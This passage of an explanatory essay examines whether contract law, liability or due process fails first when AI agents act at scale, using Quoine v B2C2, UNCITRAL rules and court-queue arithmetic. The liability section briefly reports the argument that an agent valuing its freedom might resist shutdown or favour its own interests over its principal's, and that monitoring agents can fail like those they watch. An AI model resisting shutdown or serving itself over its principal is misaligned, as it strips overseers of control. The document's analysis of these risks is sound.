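# Which legal institutions fail first when AI agents act faster and in greater numbers than courts can handle

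## How law checks conduct, and what speed and numbers change

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes an early example, Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025. Operator used a web browser to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. Its deployer is the person or company that puts it to use, as distinct from the developer, who built the underlying model.

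Courts hear disputes one at a time, mostly after the harm has happened, and each may take months or years. People have been able to live with this because they also act fairly slowly and most disputes never reach a judge. AI agents can make great numbers of purchases, contracts, claims and mistakes within seconds. Lawyers disagree about whether contract enforcement, liability for harm, or the right to a fair hearing would fail first under that load.

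### Contract, liability and due process

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. If a shop takes $80 for a pair of shoes and sends nothing, the buyer can ask a court to order a refund or damages (money to cover the loss). Hardly any buyers do this, but the shop knows that one might, which is part of why strangers can trade with each other. *Tragedy of the judiciary*, an economic study of courts, describes contracts as credible commitments for this reason, and treats timely correction as a condition for them to work. If enforcement takes five years, the promise is worth less on the day the parties make it.

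Liability covers harm, including harm between people who had no agreement with each other. Someone who carelessly injures another person has to pay. Under strict liability, they have to pay even if they were careful. The payment compensates the victim, and the prospect of having to pay gives others a reason to take precautions.

That second effect depends on victims suing. *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell, 2003) illustrates this with an accident that costs its victim $1,000 and has a 10 percent chance of happening. A $10 precaution would cut the chance to 1 percent. But a suit would cost the victim $3,000, so no victim sues, injurers don't take the precaution, and the expected loss stays at $100. If victims did sue under the same liability rule, injurers would spend the $10, and the expected total cost to society would fall to $70. That total is the $10 precaution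 plus 1 percent of $6,000, the combined cost of an accident and both sides' legal expenses.

Due process is mainly a limit on the state. Before a public body takes away someone's benefits, licence or money, or soon afterwards if the matter is urgent, it has to give notice, let the person answer, and leave the decision to someone impartial. Officials who expect a reply have a reason to check their facts first. Courts owe the same protections to the parties in private disputes, so contract and liability law also depend on due process. A court that orders a seller to pay without properly notifying the seller may well be enforcing a debt the seller doesn't owe.

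*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes what these restraints have in common as a feedback loop. A person learns the law, acts, bears the consequences and adjusts, and also learns from what happens to other people. A company acts through directors and employees, who have the bodies and feelings it lacks and who can lose their jobs or have to pay personally.

An AI agent's model may have learned a great deal of law in training, but a fine comes later and falls on somebody else, and Blycha and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that such a sanction affects what the agent does next. Kolt reaches a similar conclusion by considering the usual controls on a human agent, which are incentives before the work, monitoring during it and penalties after it. AI agents do not by default want money or fear prison, and it would be very costly for people to monitor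 large numbers of them working at superhuman speed. Kolt adds that the problem is often competence, because an AI agent may be bad at an unfamiliar task and a bonus or a fine does little to fix that.

The law usually handles this gap through attribution, the legal rule that treats a machine's act as the act of a particular person or company. If the deployer has to pay, the deployer has a reason to repair or withdraw the agent. The agent's conduct still gets corrected, but through a human and more slowly. Attribution also requires someone to know whose agent acted, and Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems that markets rely on for people and companies.

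### Why a few decided cases can guide many

Most disputes end without a judge deciding them. Gross and Syverud (1997), in *Going to Trial*, put the share that settles in the United States at 98 percent, and explain that a country with many lawyers and few judges could hardly manage otherwise. The few that don't settle set the terms for the rest. In a broken-wrist case, lawyers on both sides look up what juries have awarded for that injury and bargain around that figure. Gross and Syverud took their data from *Jury Verdicts Weekly*, a California publication that lawyers buy for this purpose.

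A case can also change what a company does. Stella Liebeck, aged 79, sued McDonald's after a cup of its coffee gave her third-degree burns. The company had received 700 complaints in the previous five years and had not considered changing its practice. The jury awarded her about $2.86 million, which the judge reduced to $640,000. McDonald's then lowered the temperature of its coffee, which made it safer for later customers without their having to sue.

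The legal scholar Marc Galanter studied this outward influence in *The Radiating Effects of Courts* (1983), at a time when other writers mostly worried about the cases flowing into courts. He argued that a ruling's effect depends heavily on its audience and on what that audience has the resources to do. With AI agents, rulings could therefore have more effect or less. A handful of developers and large deployers could read one ruling and change the behaviour of millions of agents overnight, which no court has ever managed with millions of people. But a deployer whom nobody can identify has much less reason to read it.

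Decided cases are only a rough guide to other disputes, even when courts work well. Gross and Syverud show that the disputes that reach trial are unusual, with high stakes or very uncertain outcomes. In perhaps 80 to 85 percent of the trials they studied, one side clearly won and the other clearly lost. Settlements also depend on a credible threat of trial. A defendant who expects years of delay has less reason to make a decent offer now, so slow courts affect even people who never go to court.

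### Speed and number are separate problems

Speed is a problem when the harm is complete before anyone can object. Suppose a woman asks an agent to book her a flight to her sister's wedding. The agent picks the wrong Friday, buys a non-refundable ticket and pays, all in four seconds, and she reads the confirmation an hour later. A small claims court could easily find time for this one dispute, but she has lost the moment at checkout when she would have looked at the date. If the agent paid by card, she may be able to dispute the charge. Some agents may instead use payment systems that nobody can reverse. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, mentions stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency) as one example.

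Numbers become a problem when there are more disputes than people to decide them. Suppose a grocery agent serves two million households, and a faulty update makes it add a $6 jar of spice to every basket. Customers have a full day to cancel, which is enough time to step in, but most don't notice the charge. More than a million people then have the same $6 complaint. No court could hear them one after another, and hardly anyone would pay a filing fee to be heard. Lawyers interviewed by Consumer Finance Monitor expect errors like this, repeated across thousands or even millions of transactions, to lead to class actions, in which one case decides the claims of a whole group.

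Speed and numbers call for different remedies. Only a check before or during the purchase, such as a confirmation step or a spending limit, would have stopped the wrong ticket, so adding judges would not have helped. Once the spice jars have arrived, the customers need a cheap way to get many small claims decided, or a way to have them all decided together. The two problems will often occur together, since an agent that acts in seconds can repeat its mistake just as quickly.

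### Delay, error and reach

An institution has failed when it no longer does its job for most of the people entitled to it, even if it still operates. Three measures help to tell when that has happened:

- Delay is the time between making a claim and getting a decision.
- Error is the share of decisions that come out wrong on the facts or the law. It includes cases that a person lost only because they never received notice.
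- Reach is the share of wronged people who can get a decision. Someone who settles still counts, provided they could have carried on to a decision.

Many people could not afford to use the courts long before AI agents. Shavell's rule is that people sue when they expect to gain more than the suit will cost them. In his example, 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $250 an hour costs $5,000, so a person with a smaller loss would usually not sue even if certain to win. Small claims courts and consumer complaint schemes exist partly for this reason. Any judgement about whether AI agents have made legal institutions fail has to take into account the people who were already shut out.

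A court or agency can also improve one measure at the expense of another. It can shorten its queue by deciding hastily, which raises error, or by charging a higher fee, which lowers reach. A court with a short queue may therefore be working well, or it may have turned most people away. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes the second choice in public services generally. It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents (including ordinary chatbots), that strains a public body. It finds that fees, filing limits and compulsory in-person visits are the quickest response but often make access less equal.

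### From transactions to cases

As a hypothetical example, if 0.1 percent of 1 billion purchases lead to a dispute, there are 1 million disputes. If people sue over 1 percent of those disputes, the courts receive 10,000 cases.

1,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10,000

AI could change all three figures on the left. The table varies them one at a time and then together. All of its numbers are invented.

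| What changes | Transactions | Share disputed | Share of disputes sued on | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 10,000 |
| Agents buy ten times as much | 10 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 100,000 |
| Agents make fewer mistakes | 1 billion | 0.02% | 1% | 2,000 |
| Suing becomes cheaper | 1 billion | 0.1% | 5% | 50,000 |
| All of these | 10 billion | 0.02% | 5% | 100,000 |

The number of transactions seems likely to rise, since an agent can shop while its principal is asleep. The share that will be disputed is harder to predict. A careful agent would read the terms of sale, which few people do, and so avoid some disputes. But it might also dispute a 40-cent overcharge that a person would have missed. Agents may also create new kinds of dispute. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* (2026) raises the case in which nobody can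 explain what an agent agreed to, or on whose authority.

The last figure could rise the most. In the starting case people let 99 disputes out of 100 go, so the number of cases could rise a hundredfold without anyone buying more or any agent making more mistakes. The figure is low mostly because of cost, and AI lowers the cost of writing a claim. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines an agent that buys market data, never receives it, and then sues the seller or demands a refund on its own initiative. Current law would make it hard for an agent to sue in its own name, but an agent that prepares papers for its principal to file would have much the same effect on the caseload.

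There is some evidence that people make more requests when requests take less effort. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for reporting municipal problems, which led to a 33 percent increase in reports and had nothing to do with language models. They also collected 84 recent surges in demand for public services, in 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources had attributed to AI. In almost all of them, people used a language model to write the text and did everything else by hand. The researchers acknowledge that these cases can't show how much of any surge AI caused. The cases also can't show how common surges are, because the researchers looked only for surges. But they suggest that making text easier to produce may be enough to strain an office, well before agents file anything by themselves.

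Some disputes will be resolved outside court. A cardholder can challenge a payment through a chargeback, which returns the money unless the merchant proves that the cardholder authorised the purchase. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) raises the question of how a merchant can prove this when an agent made the payment. If merchants can't, buyers may win chargebacks easily and have no need to sue, or merchants may start blocking agents.

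More lawsuits can make people safer, or they can just add legal costs. If the cost of suing in Shavell's accident example fell from $3,000 to, say, $500, victims would sue over their $1,000 losses, injurers would start spending $10 on precautions, and the law would protect people it used to leave out. In another of Shavell's examples, an accident costs $10,000 and no precaution can prevent it. Victims still sue because they gain by it, and the suits add an average of $500 in legal costs per potential accident without making anyone safer. Cheap claims probably bring some of both kinds, and a court has to read a claim to tell which kind it is.

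### What happens when a court nears its capacity

The simplest model of a queue has one server, who takes cases in the order they arrive. Cases come in at random moments, and some take longer than others. The average time from filing to decision is then

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of cases the court can decide in a month and arrivals is the number that come in. Suppose the capacity is 100. With 90 arrivals a month, the average time is 1/(100 − 90) = 0.1 month, or about three days. With 99 arrivals, it is 1/(100 − 99) = 1 month. Arrivals went up by a tenth and the time went up tenfold.

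This happens because cases come in bunches. A court with 90 arrivals a month has room for ten more, so it can clear a sudden bunch of 20 in about two months. With 99 arrivals it has room for only one more, and the same bunch takes about 20 months. The court can't catch up by using hours that went idle in an earlier quiet week.

Above 100 arrivals a month, the formula stops applying because the average is no longer stable. At 110 arrivals, the backlog grows by ten cases a month for as long as cases arrive at that rate. At 1,000 arrivals, roughly what a tenfold increase in transactions would bring, it grows by 900 a month. After a year, the court would have 10,800 cases waiting, which is nine years' work.

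Real courts differ from this model in several ways, some of which help. They have more than one judge, they can take urgent cases first, and most of their cases settle and leave the line. A class action can resolve a million identical claims with a single decision, which would suit the case of the two million spice jars. But the model also assumes that cases arrive independently, and after a faulty update to a popular agent they would all arrive in the same week.

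Court capacity can change too, though perhaps not quickly. Governments can hire judges or give them better software. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who bring federal cases without a lawyer, points out that these people can start using a cheap public AI tool immediately, while courts must first satisfy procurement rules and ethical standards.

The biggest difference is that people react to the queue. When the wait gets long enough, some give up, and the backlog stops growing. The legal scholar George Priest suggested in 1989 that this also works in reverse. As Bielen, Peeters and colleagues explain his theory in *Backlogs and litigation rates* (2018), a reform that shortens delay attracts new suits, which cancel the improvement. The evidence that delay always comes back is not conclusive. *The duration of personal injury litigation* (2000) tested the idea on a programme to reduce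 delay and found that cases got shorter with no sign that the trial rate rose, though extra demand could also appear outside trials.

If Priest is even partly right, an overloaded court's queue will be long but seldom endless, because many people will decide not to bother with court. The damage will then be less in longer delays than in fewer people using the courts, which is much harder to measure. AI agents might also weaken this limit on the queue. Waiting takes up a person's time and causes worry, but an agent can check on a claim once a day without either problem, so its principal may have little reason to drop out.

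### Four views of what gives way first

Some lawyers expect existing contract law to hold, because courts have always adapted old doctrines to new technology case by case, and the law of agency may already bind a company to the deals its software makes. Others think liability will fail first, since it relies on people's fear of having to pay later, and an agent or an owner nobody can find has little to fear. Another worry is that people will lose the right to a hearing, because the quickest way for a court or government agency to limit a surge of claims is to make claiming harder for everyone. Blycha and colleagues argue that courts acting after the event can't keep up with agents in any of these areas, and that software will have to check each act against the law as the agent takes it.

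## The view that existing contract law will hold

Lawyers who expect contract law to hold treat an AI agent as a tool. If a company uses a tool to make an offer, the company has made the offer, and nobody needs to ask what the tool understood.

Courts were applying contract law to automated transactions long before AI agents existed. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 another English court held insurers to policies that software had issued automatically using the insurers' criteria, including policies the insurers did not yet know about. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal drew on this reasoning to decide that two trading programs had made binding contracts at night with nobody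 monitoring them.

In contract disputes, courts also usually go by what a reasonable person would have understood from the parties' words and conduct, rather than what the parties privately thought. If a shop's website offers a kettle for $30 and a customer clicks "buy", there is a contract, even though no employee of the shop had that kettle in mind. This approach extends quite easily to a machine with no thoughts of its own.

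The tool rule is also easy to apply. If the user of an agent is always bound by its acts, the parties can tell who is bound without going to a judge, whether the agent makes one purchase or ten million.

### The electronic-agent statutes

The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or looked at the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which also covers New York, has a similar rule but requires that the electronic agent's act be legally attributable to the person to be bound.

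The official comments to the uniform act describe electronic agents as tools and state that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. The comments also anticipate programs that learn from experience. The act has no separate rule for these programs, and courts were expected to interpret its definition of an electronic agent in light of later developments.

Section 10 deals with errors. Suppose a man ordering from a shop's website types 100 instead of 10. If the site gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error, he can escape its effect, provided he tells the shop promptly, takes reasonable steps to return the goods, and has not used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms of sale, which gives it a good reason to show a confirmation page. If two parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors and one of them skips it, the other can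 escape the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught.

These rules protect people who make an error when dealing with someone else's machine. They do much less for the woman in the previous section whose agent bought a ticket for the wrong Friday. Section 10 lets individuals undo only their own errors, and her agent made this one while dealing with the airline's booking system. She must rely on the general law of mistake and whatever the airline's terms allow.

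The United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts, adopted in 2005, has similar rules for cross-border business. Under Article 12, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract merely because no person reviewed what the automated systems did. Article 14 lets a person withdraw a typing error if the other side's system gave no chance to correct it. The Convention doesn't cover purchases for personal or household use, so it would not help the woman either.

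Both texts establish that a contract can exist without a person reviewing it. They are less useful when several companies helped run the system, or when an agent works exactly as designed and still does something nobody wanted. Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, argues that the older UN texts don't adequately address AI autonomy and that a newer model law is meant to do so.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

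The newer text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. A model law has no force of its own, but legislatures can copy all or part of it. According to the accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), the Model Law is based on the assumption that existing contract law can handle automated contracts, and is meant only to remove obstacles to applying that law.

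The Model Law expressly covers non-deterministic systems, such as AI agents that may act differently when given the same task twice. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it, whether or not the system that made it is deterministic. Under Article 10, a company can't excuse breaking a legal rule just by pointing out that it used an automated system.

Article 7 deals with attribution. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act something was, that procedure applies. If they haven't, the act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL wants courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the act, and lists some things to consider:

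- who deployed the system
- who controlled its settings, and the act itself
- who benefited
- what the contract was for
- what is usual in the trade and between these parties

The person doesn't need to have known about the particular act, and can't avoid attribution just because the result was a surprise.

Suppose a traveller books a hotel through an agent that a technology company hosts. The booking would normally be the traveller's, because the traveller used the agent to get a room. The Model Law leaves it to other law to determine whether the traveller can then recover money from the technology company. It also does not cover harm to people outside the deal, which is the subject of the next section.

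Article 8 prevents a party from relying on an act by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected the act and the relying party knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it. The rule covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and agents that work as designed but produce unexpected results.

The woman with the wrong ticket might satisfy the first condition, but the airline could not have known which Friday she wanted, so she would still have to pay. She would be in much the same position if a human assistant had picked the wrong date.

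Large numbers could make the second condition easier to meet. In the earlier example of the faulty grocery agent, one basket with an unwanted jar of spice looks normal, but a grocer who receives a million baskets that all gained the same jar overnight could reasonably be expected to suspect a fault. Article 8 might then stop the grocer from charging for any of the jars. The rule may therefore suit mass errors better than single ones, though a court would have to accept this argument.

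Legislatures can leave Article 8 out. Some participants in the drafting felt that a special rule was unnecessary and might interfere with national law and trade customs. Article 8 also departs from UNCITRAL's usual aim of having the same law for a contract however the parties make it. The drafters considered another rule, on how to establish what a party knew or intended when a machine acted for it. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which it was put to use, but the drafters left the question to judges.

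It isn't clear that any country has enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's overview of which states have enacted its texts had no column for it as of 1 September 2026 (UNCITRAL, 2026), so a state could have enacted it without appearing there. For comparison, by 2024 more than 90 states had enacted the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. The 2005 Convention was in force in 18 states, and more than 30 had put its main provisions into their own law.

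The Parliament of Mauritius' *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* recognises contracts formed through "automated message systems". That term comes from the Convention, so the act is not evidence that Mauritius has enacted the 2024 Model Law. Other countries may adopt the 2024 Model Law indirectly. Atkinson (2026) reports that the Commonwealth adopted a separate Model Law on Digital Trade for its 56 member countries in September 2025. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in a Canadian legal magazine, the aim is to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the 2024 Model Law.

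In 2025 the European Law Institute, which drafts model rules for legislatures to consider, adopted its *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. They are much broader than the UNCITRAL text because they cover the contract under which a consumer gets the assistant as well as the contracts the assistant then makes. The woman with the wrong ticket has both kinds of contract, one with the airline, which did nothing wrong, and one with the company that supplied her agent. Her better complaint is probably against the supplier.

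### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

*Quoine v B2C2* shows how the tool rule applies to a very bad bargain. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can find someone to trade with. An officer of the company put its share of market-making trades at about 98 percent. A program placed Quoine's orders using prices from other exchanges.

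On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program. The program could no longer fetch prices, so it stopped placing new orders for trades between the cryptocurrencies ether and bitcoin. No error message appeared, because error messages were switched off. Over the next six days traders used up the existing orders, and few new ones replaced them.

Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. The exchange's software constantly checked whether they could repay, using the orders then on offer. By 19 April so few orders were left that the software wrongly classed both customers as unable to repay. It began automatically buying ether for them at the best available price to pay off their loans.

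The best available price soon became far worse than the market price. B2C2, another trading company, used software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely by himself. It normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had also given it a fallback price so that it could keep running if there were too few orders to work from. That price was 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market price of roughly 0.04 bitcoin.

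The exchange's software bought about 309 ether from B2C2 in 13 trades, at 10 bitcoin per ether or slightly less. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin, compared with roughly 12 at the market price. The buyers' accounts did not hold most of that bitcoin. Pulsar, one of the buyers, had about 13.5 bitcoin, but the software sold 3,000 on its behalf.

At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked it to call urgently. Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's user agreement that made filled orders irreversible.

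### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was mistake, and contract law is fairly strict about when a mistake excuses a party. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought oats in the belief that they were old, and refused them when they turned out to be new. The English judges held that a buyer can't escape the contract merely because he was wrong about the oats, even if the seller noticed and kept quiet. The buyer can escape if the seller knew that the buyer thought the seller was promising old oats.

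Singapore law has two versions of the doctrine. A contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both depend on what the other party knew or should have known, and nobody at B2C2 knew anything about the 13 trades when they took place.

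Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal found for B2C2. In their view, the buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, but this was not a mistake about a term of the contracts, because the programs had traded at the prices they were meant to produce.

The majority then considered what would follow if this were the right kind of mistake. They held that with deterministic programs, the knowledge that matters is the programmer's. They asked whether Boonen had written the software when he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. The answer to both was no. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he thought a sale at that price unlikely.

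The test also applies if a programmer, or whoever is running the program, discovers after the code was written that the other side's system has broken and leaves the program on to profit. But the discovery has to come before the contract is made, and Boonen's email came the morning after.

Lord Mance, the fifth judge, disagreed. He accepted that the case did not fit the stricter version of mistake, but argued that the more flexible version should adapt. In his view, any reasonable trader who learned of the trades in the circumstances of that night could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen himself did straight away. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and he would have let Quoine cancel the trades.

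The majority's approach gives traders more certainty. Everyone on the exchange had chosen to trade by program without reserving a right to review each deal, and the judges saw no principled reason to give them that right afterwards. But it is very hard to prove that only a mistaken person would ever accept a price. Boonen had in mind some extraordinary market event that might make 10 bitcoin a sensible price, and that possibility was enough to defeat such proof even though no such event had ever happened.

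I think most traders would agree that Lord Mance's test gives the fairer result here, but it depends on the error being obvious. A price 250 times too high is clearly an error, but one 15 percent too high could be the result of a fault, a shortage or a seller hoping someone will pay it. His solution is also harder to apply once other people are involved. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. No one argued that this prevented cancellation, but in another case it might.

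### Agents whose output no programmer foresaw

Both programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, and the majority relied on that in its reasoning. A programmer who sets a fallback price has at least thought about the price. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

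Suppose a shop's AI agent lists a $2,000 camera for $20. A woman has told her own agent to look for bargains, and it buys the camera. The shop wants to cancel the sale. Whose knowledge should a court consider?

The engineers who built the buyer's model are the closest to being its programmers, but they work for a company that is not a party to the deal and have never thought about this camera. The buyer is a more natural choice, since the majority also mentioned the person running the program. She knew only that she had asked for bargains. If the test is her knowledge, the shop probably loses, and people will be safer from claims of mistake the more they leave to their agents.

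Low and Mik, two academic critics of the trial judgment, had warned that parties who contract by algorithm might become immune from the doctrine altogether, because they never know about the other side's mistake in time. The majority replied that the programmer needn't foresee the exact mistake, as long as he had that type of mistake in mind and meant to exploit it. This test works for someone who plants an absurd price in the hope that a faulty program will accept it, but an instruction to find bargains is too vague to reveal much about anyone's intentions.

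Unlike the programs in *Quoine*, many AI agents produce a written record of their reasoning. Suppose the buyer's agent had written "this price is probably an error, buy before it changes". If a human employee had thought that, a court would normally treat the employer as knowing it too. But UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no independent will, and on that view the agent has no knowledge to attribute to the buyer. The record might still be good evidence that the error was obvious. It seems odd, though, for a buyer to be better off because a machine spotted the mistake instead of an employee.

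Lord Mance's test avoids the problem because it doesn't require anyone to have known anything at the time. Article 8 of the Model Law partly avoids it, because it is enough that the buyer should have known. But Article 8 does not settle how much the court should imagine the buyer seeing. Imagining a reasonable person who was asleep, and so knew nothing about the camera, leads towards the majority's result in *Quoine*, while imagining one who was watching the screen, and would have known at once, leads towards Lord Mance's.

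Now suppose the shop's agent mistakenly lists the $2,000 camera for $20, and the buyer's agent, told to buy one, orders 50. The buyer owes $1,000 for cameras worth $100,000.

The ordinary doctrines of mistake fit this case badly. Unilateral mistake covers cases where one side was mistaken and the other took advantage, while common mistake covers cases where both sides made the same mistake. Here there are two different mistakes, and neither person knew about either of them. If a court followed the *Quoine* majority, the contract would probably stand and the shop would lose $99,000.

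Under Article 8, the court would look at each act separately. A reasonable buyer should have suspected that the price was a mistake, so the shop could probably get out of the contract. The shop had no reason to suspect the quantity, so if only the quantity had been wrong, the buyer would owe $100,000. The result therefore depends less on how serious each error was than on whether the other side could have noticed it.

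An older rule covers real misunderstandings. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), a contract described cotton arriving on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, the buyer meant one and the seller the other, and the court did not make the buyer pay. To use that rule, a court has to find out what each side meant. If two AI agents choose the ship and neither principal has heard of it, there may be no intention for the court to find.

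Courts won't need to answer these questions every time, because if both sides dislike the deal, they can cancel it. The hard cases are those in which one side has gained from the errors and wants to keep the gain.

### Agreeing on the risk in advance

People who think contract law will hold reply that the parties can decide who bears the risk before their agents start trading, so nobody has to ask what a programmer or a machine knew. Article 7 puts the parties' agreement first, and Article 8 applies only if they haven't agreed otherwise.

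The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are working on standard terms for this purpose. The seventh version of *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) came out in May 2026 and is a working draft that the Institute has not approved. The basic term makes each business responsible for what its own system does, and the parties then choose what to do about "unexpected outcomes".

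For example, a café chain and a coffee roaster sign a contract that lets their agents trade up to 500 kg at a time. The chain sets its own agent to buy 50 kg a week. One night the agent orders 400 kg. The draft has three definitions of an unexpected outcome, and they lead to different answers:

| An outcome is unexpected if it | Is the 400 kg order unexpected? |
|---|---|
| falls outside the limits in the contract | No, because the limit is 500 kg |
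| was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Open to argument |
| departs from the limits the user set in line with the contract | Yes, because the chain set 50 kg |

The parties also choose what happens after an unexpected order. In one version, the chain is not bound by the order. In another, it can only object, and both sides then review the order and decide whether to release it. In a third, it must give prompt notice that it rejects the order, or it stays bound. A fourth lets the chain either reject the order or keep it, which could be valuable if the price of coffee moved overnight. The main limit on that choice is the need for prompt notice.

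Businesses can go further and list which agents each side may use. Under one option, a company that uses an unlisted agent has to accept whatever the agent does and compensate the other side for any loss.

Terms like these would probably prevent many disputes between companies that regularly trade with each other. But Quoine thought it had such a term, because four weeks before the trades it had posted a risk statement on its website that would have let it cancel transactions made at an "aberrant value". The Singapore Court of Appeal held that the statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it. The contract did include the term making filled orders irreversible. Lord Mance said that people could always have dealt with mistakes by agreement, and that the law of mistake developed for cases where they had not.

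The reply is also weaker for agents that deal with strangers. UNCITRAL found that businesses were using automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk deals or on platforms with agreed rules, but it expects AI to extend the practice to deals with no prior agreement. Contracts with consumers are also harder, because the law on unfair terms limits what a business can make them accept. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner acknowledge that their terms would need changes before anyone used them with consumers.

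Even between businesses, agreed terms don't always avoid the original question. If a term depends on what was "reasonable to expect", a court must still decide what people should have expected from a machine. Terms that require prompt notice also assume that someone will spot the problem. When an agent places 10,000 orders a night, finding an unusual one in time is a substantial task that might require another agent.

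### Who is bound and who can enforce

The view is largely convincing about who is bound. The starting point in the statutes, the Model Law and the judgments in *Quoine* is that people are bound by the contracts their machines make. The remaining disagreement is about when they can escape those contracts. This matters a great deal to someone who has sold bitcoin at a 250th of its price, but it will not affect most transactions.

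Enforcement is a different matter. *Quoine* took a long time even though both sides were known, had lawyers and were arguing over a large sum:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April 2017 | The programs make the 13 trades |
| 20 April 2017 | Quoine reverses them |
| 5 December 2017 | The court hears B2C2's request for judgment without a full trial |
| 14 March 2019 | B2C2 wins at trial |
| 14 October 2019 | The Court of Appeal hears Quoine's appeal |
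| 24 February 2020 | The Court of Appeal rules on the contracts |

The Singapore International Commercial Court refused a request for a quick judgment in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2017), and the final ruling came 1,041 days after the trades. Even then, B2C2 did not know how much it would receive, because the court had left damages for a later stage. The trial judge had also refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, since its price had risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

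The appeal weakened B2C2's position in one respect. The trial judge had ruled that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2, which would generally have protected the bitcoin from Quoine's other creditors. The Singapore Court of Appeal disagreed and left B2C2 with an ordinary claim for breach of contract, which was worth only as much as Quoine could pay.

Some of the delay should not recur, because the case raised new questions and later traders can read the answers and settle. But the majority's test depends on what a particular programmer was thinking, which a court can only find out by hearing evidence, as it did from Boonen. With thousands of disputes about differently configured agents, courts would have to hear such evidence repeatedly. Lord Mance's test would be easier to apply in bulk, because a court could often compare the price with the market price at that moment. If the number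 of disputes grows as much as some expect, this advantage may become a stronger argument for his view than the fairness of the result.

Even before AI agents, most small claims were not worth taking to court, and clear rules about who is bound don't change that. A seller may also have a valid contract with a buyer it can't identify. The Model Law makes the user of an agent answerable for its acts, but leaves it to other laws whether anyone must disclose who that user is.

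## The view that liability fails first

A business that can't tell who stands behind an AI agent can refuse to deal with it, and some banks already do. Blycha and colleagues quote Jeff McMillan, a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who says banks have no agreed way to verify a customer's agent or to decide who is liable when it goes wrong.

The victim of an accident has no such choice. A stranger's agent can wipe a company's records before anyone at the company has heard of the agent. The company can't set terms in advance, ask for a deposit or look into the owner's finances, so it can only ask for compensation afterwards. This is the main reason to think liability will fail before contract.

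Liability could also fail without overloading the courts, because courts see only the harms that somebody sues over. Victims won't sue if they can't find out whose agent harmed them, if they lost too little to bother, or if the deployer has no money.

### Controlling agents and the people behind them

Developers could try to make AI agents care about fines or prison, but Kolt finds that this might make things worse. An agent with its own money to protect would have a reason to put its interests ahead of its principal's, the conflict that agency law exists to control. An agent that valued its freedom might resist a shutdown. Switching off a harmful agent can also be costly if a business depends on it.

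The law therefore has to work through the people behind the agent, but having a person check everything a fast agent does would remove most of the benefit of using it. Companies can use other AI agents as monitors. Kolt thinks this is promising, but notes that the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and that people may come to trust the arrangement too much. Someone also still has to act on the problems a monitor finds.

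Some companies don't know they are deployers. Blycha and colleagues believe that employees in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They argue that the directors ought to know, so ignorance would be no excuse. But the threat of liability can't do much to improve decisions the directors don't know about.

### The legal attribution gap

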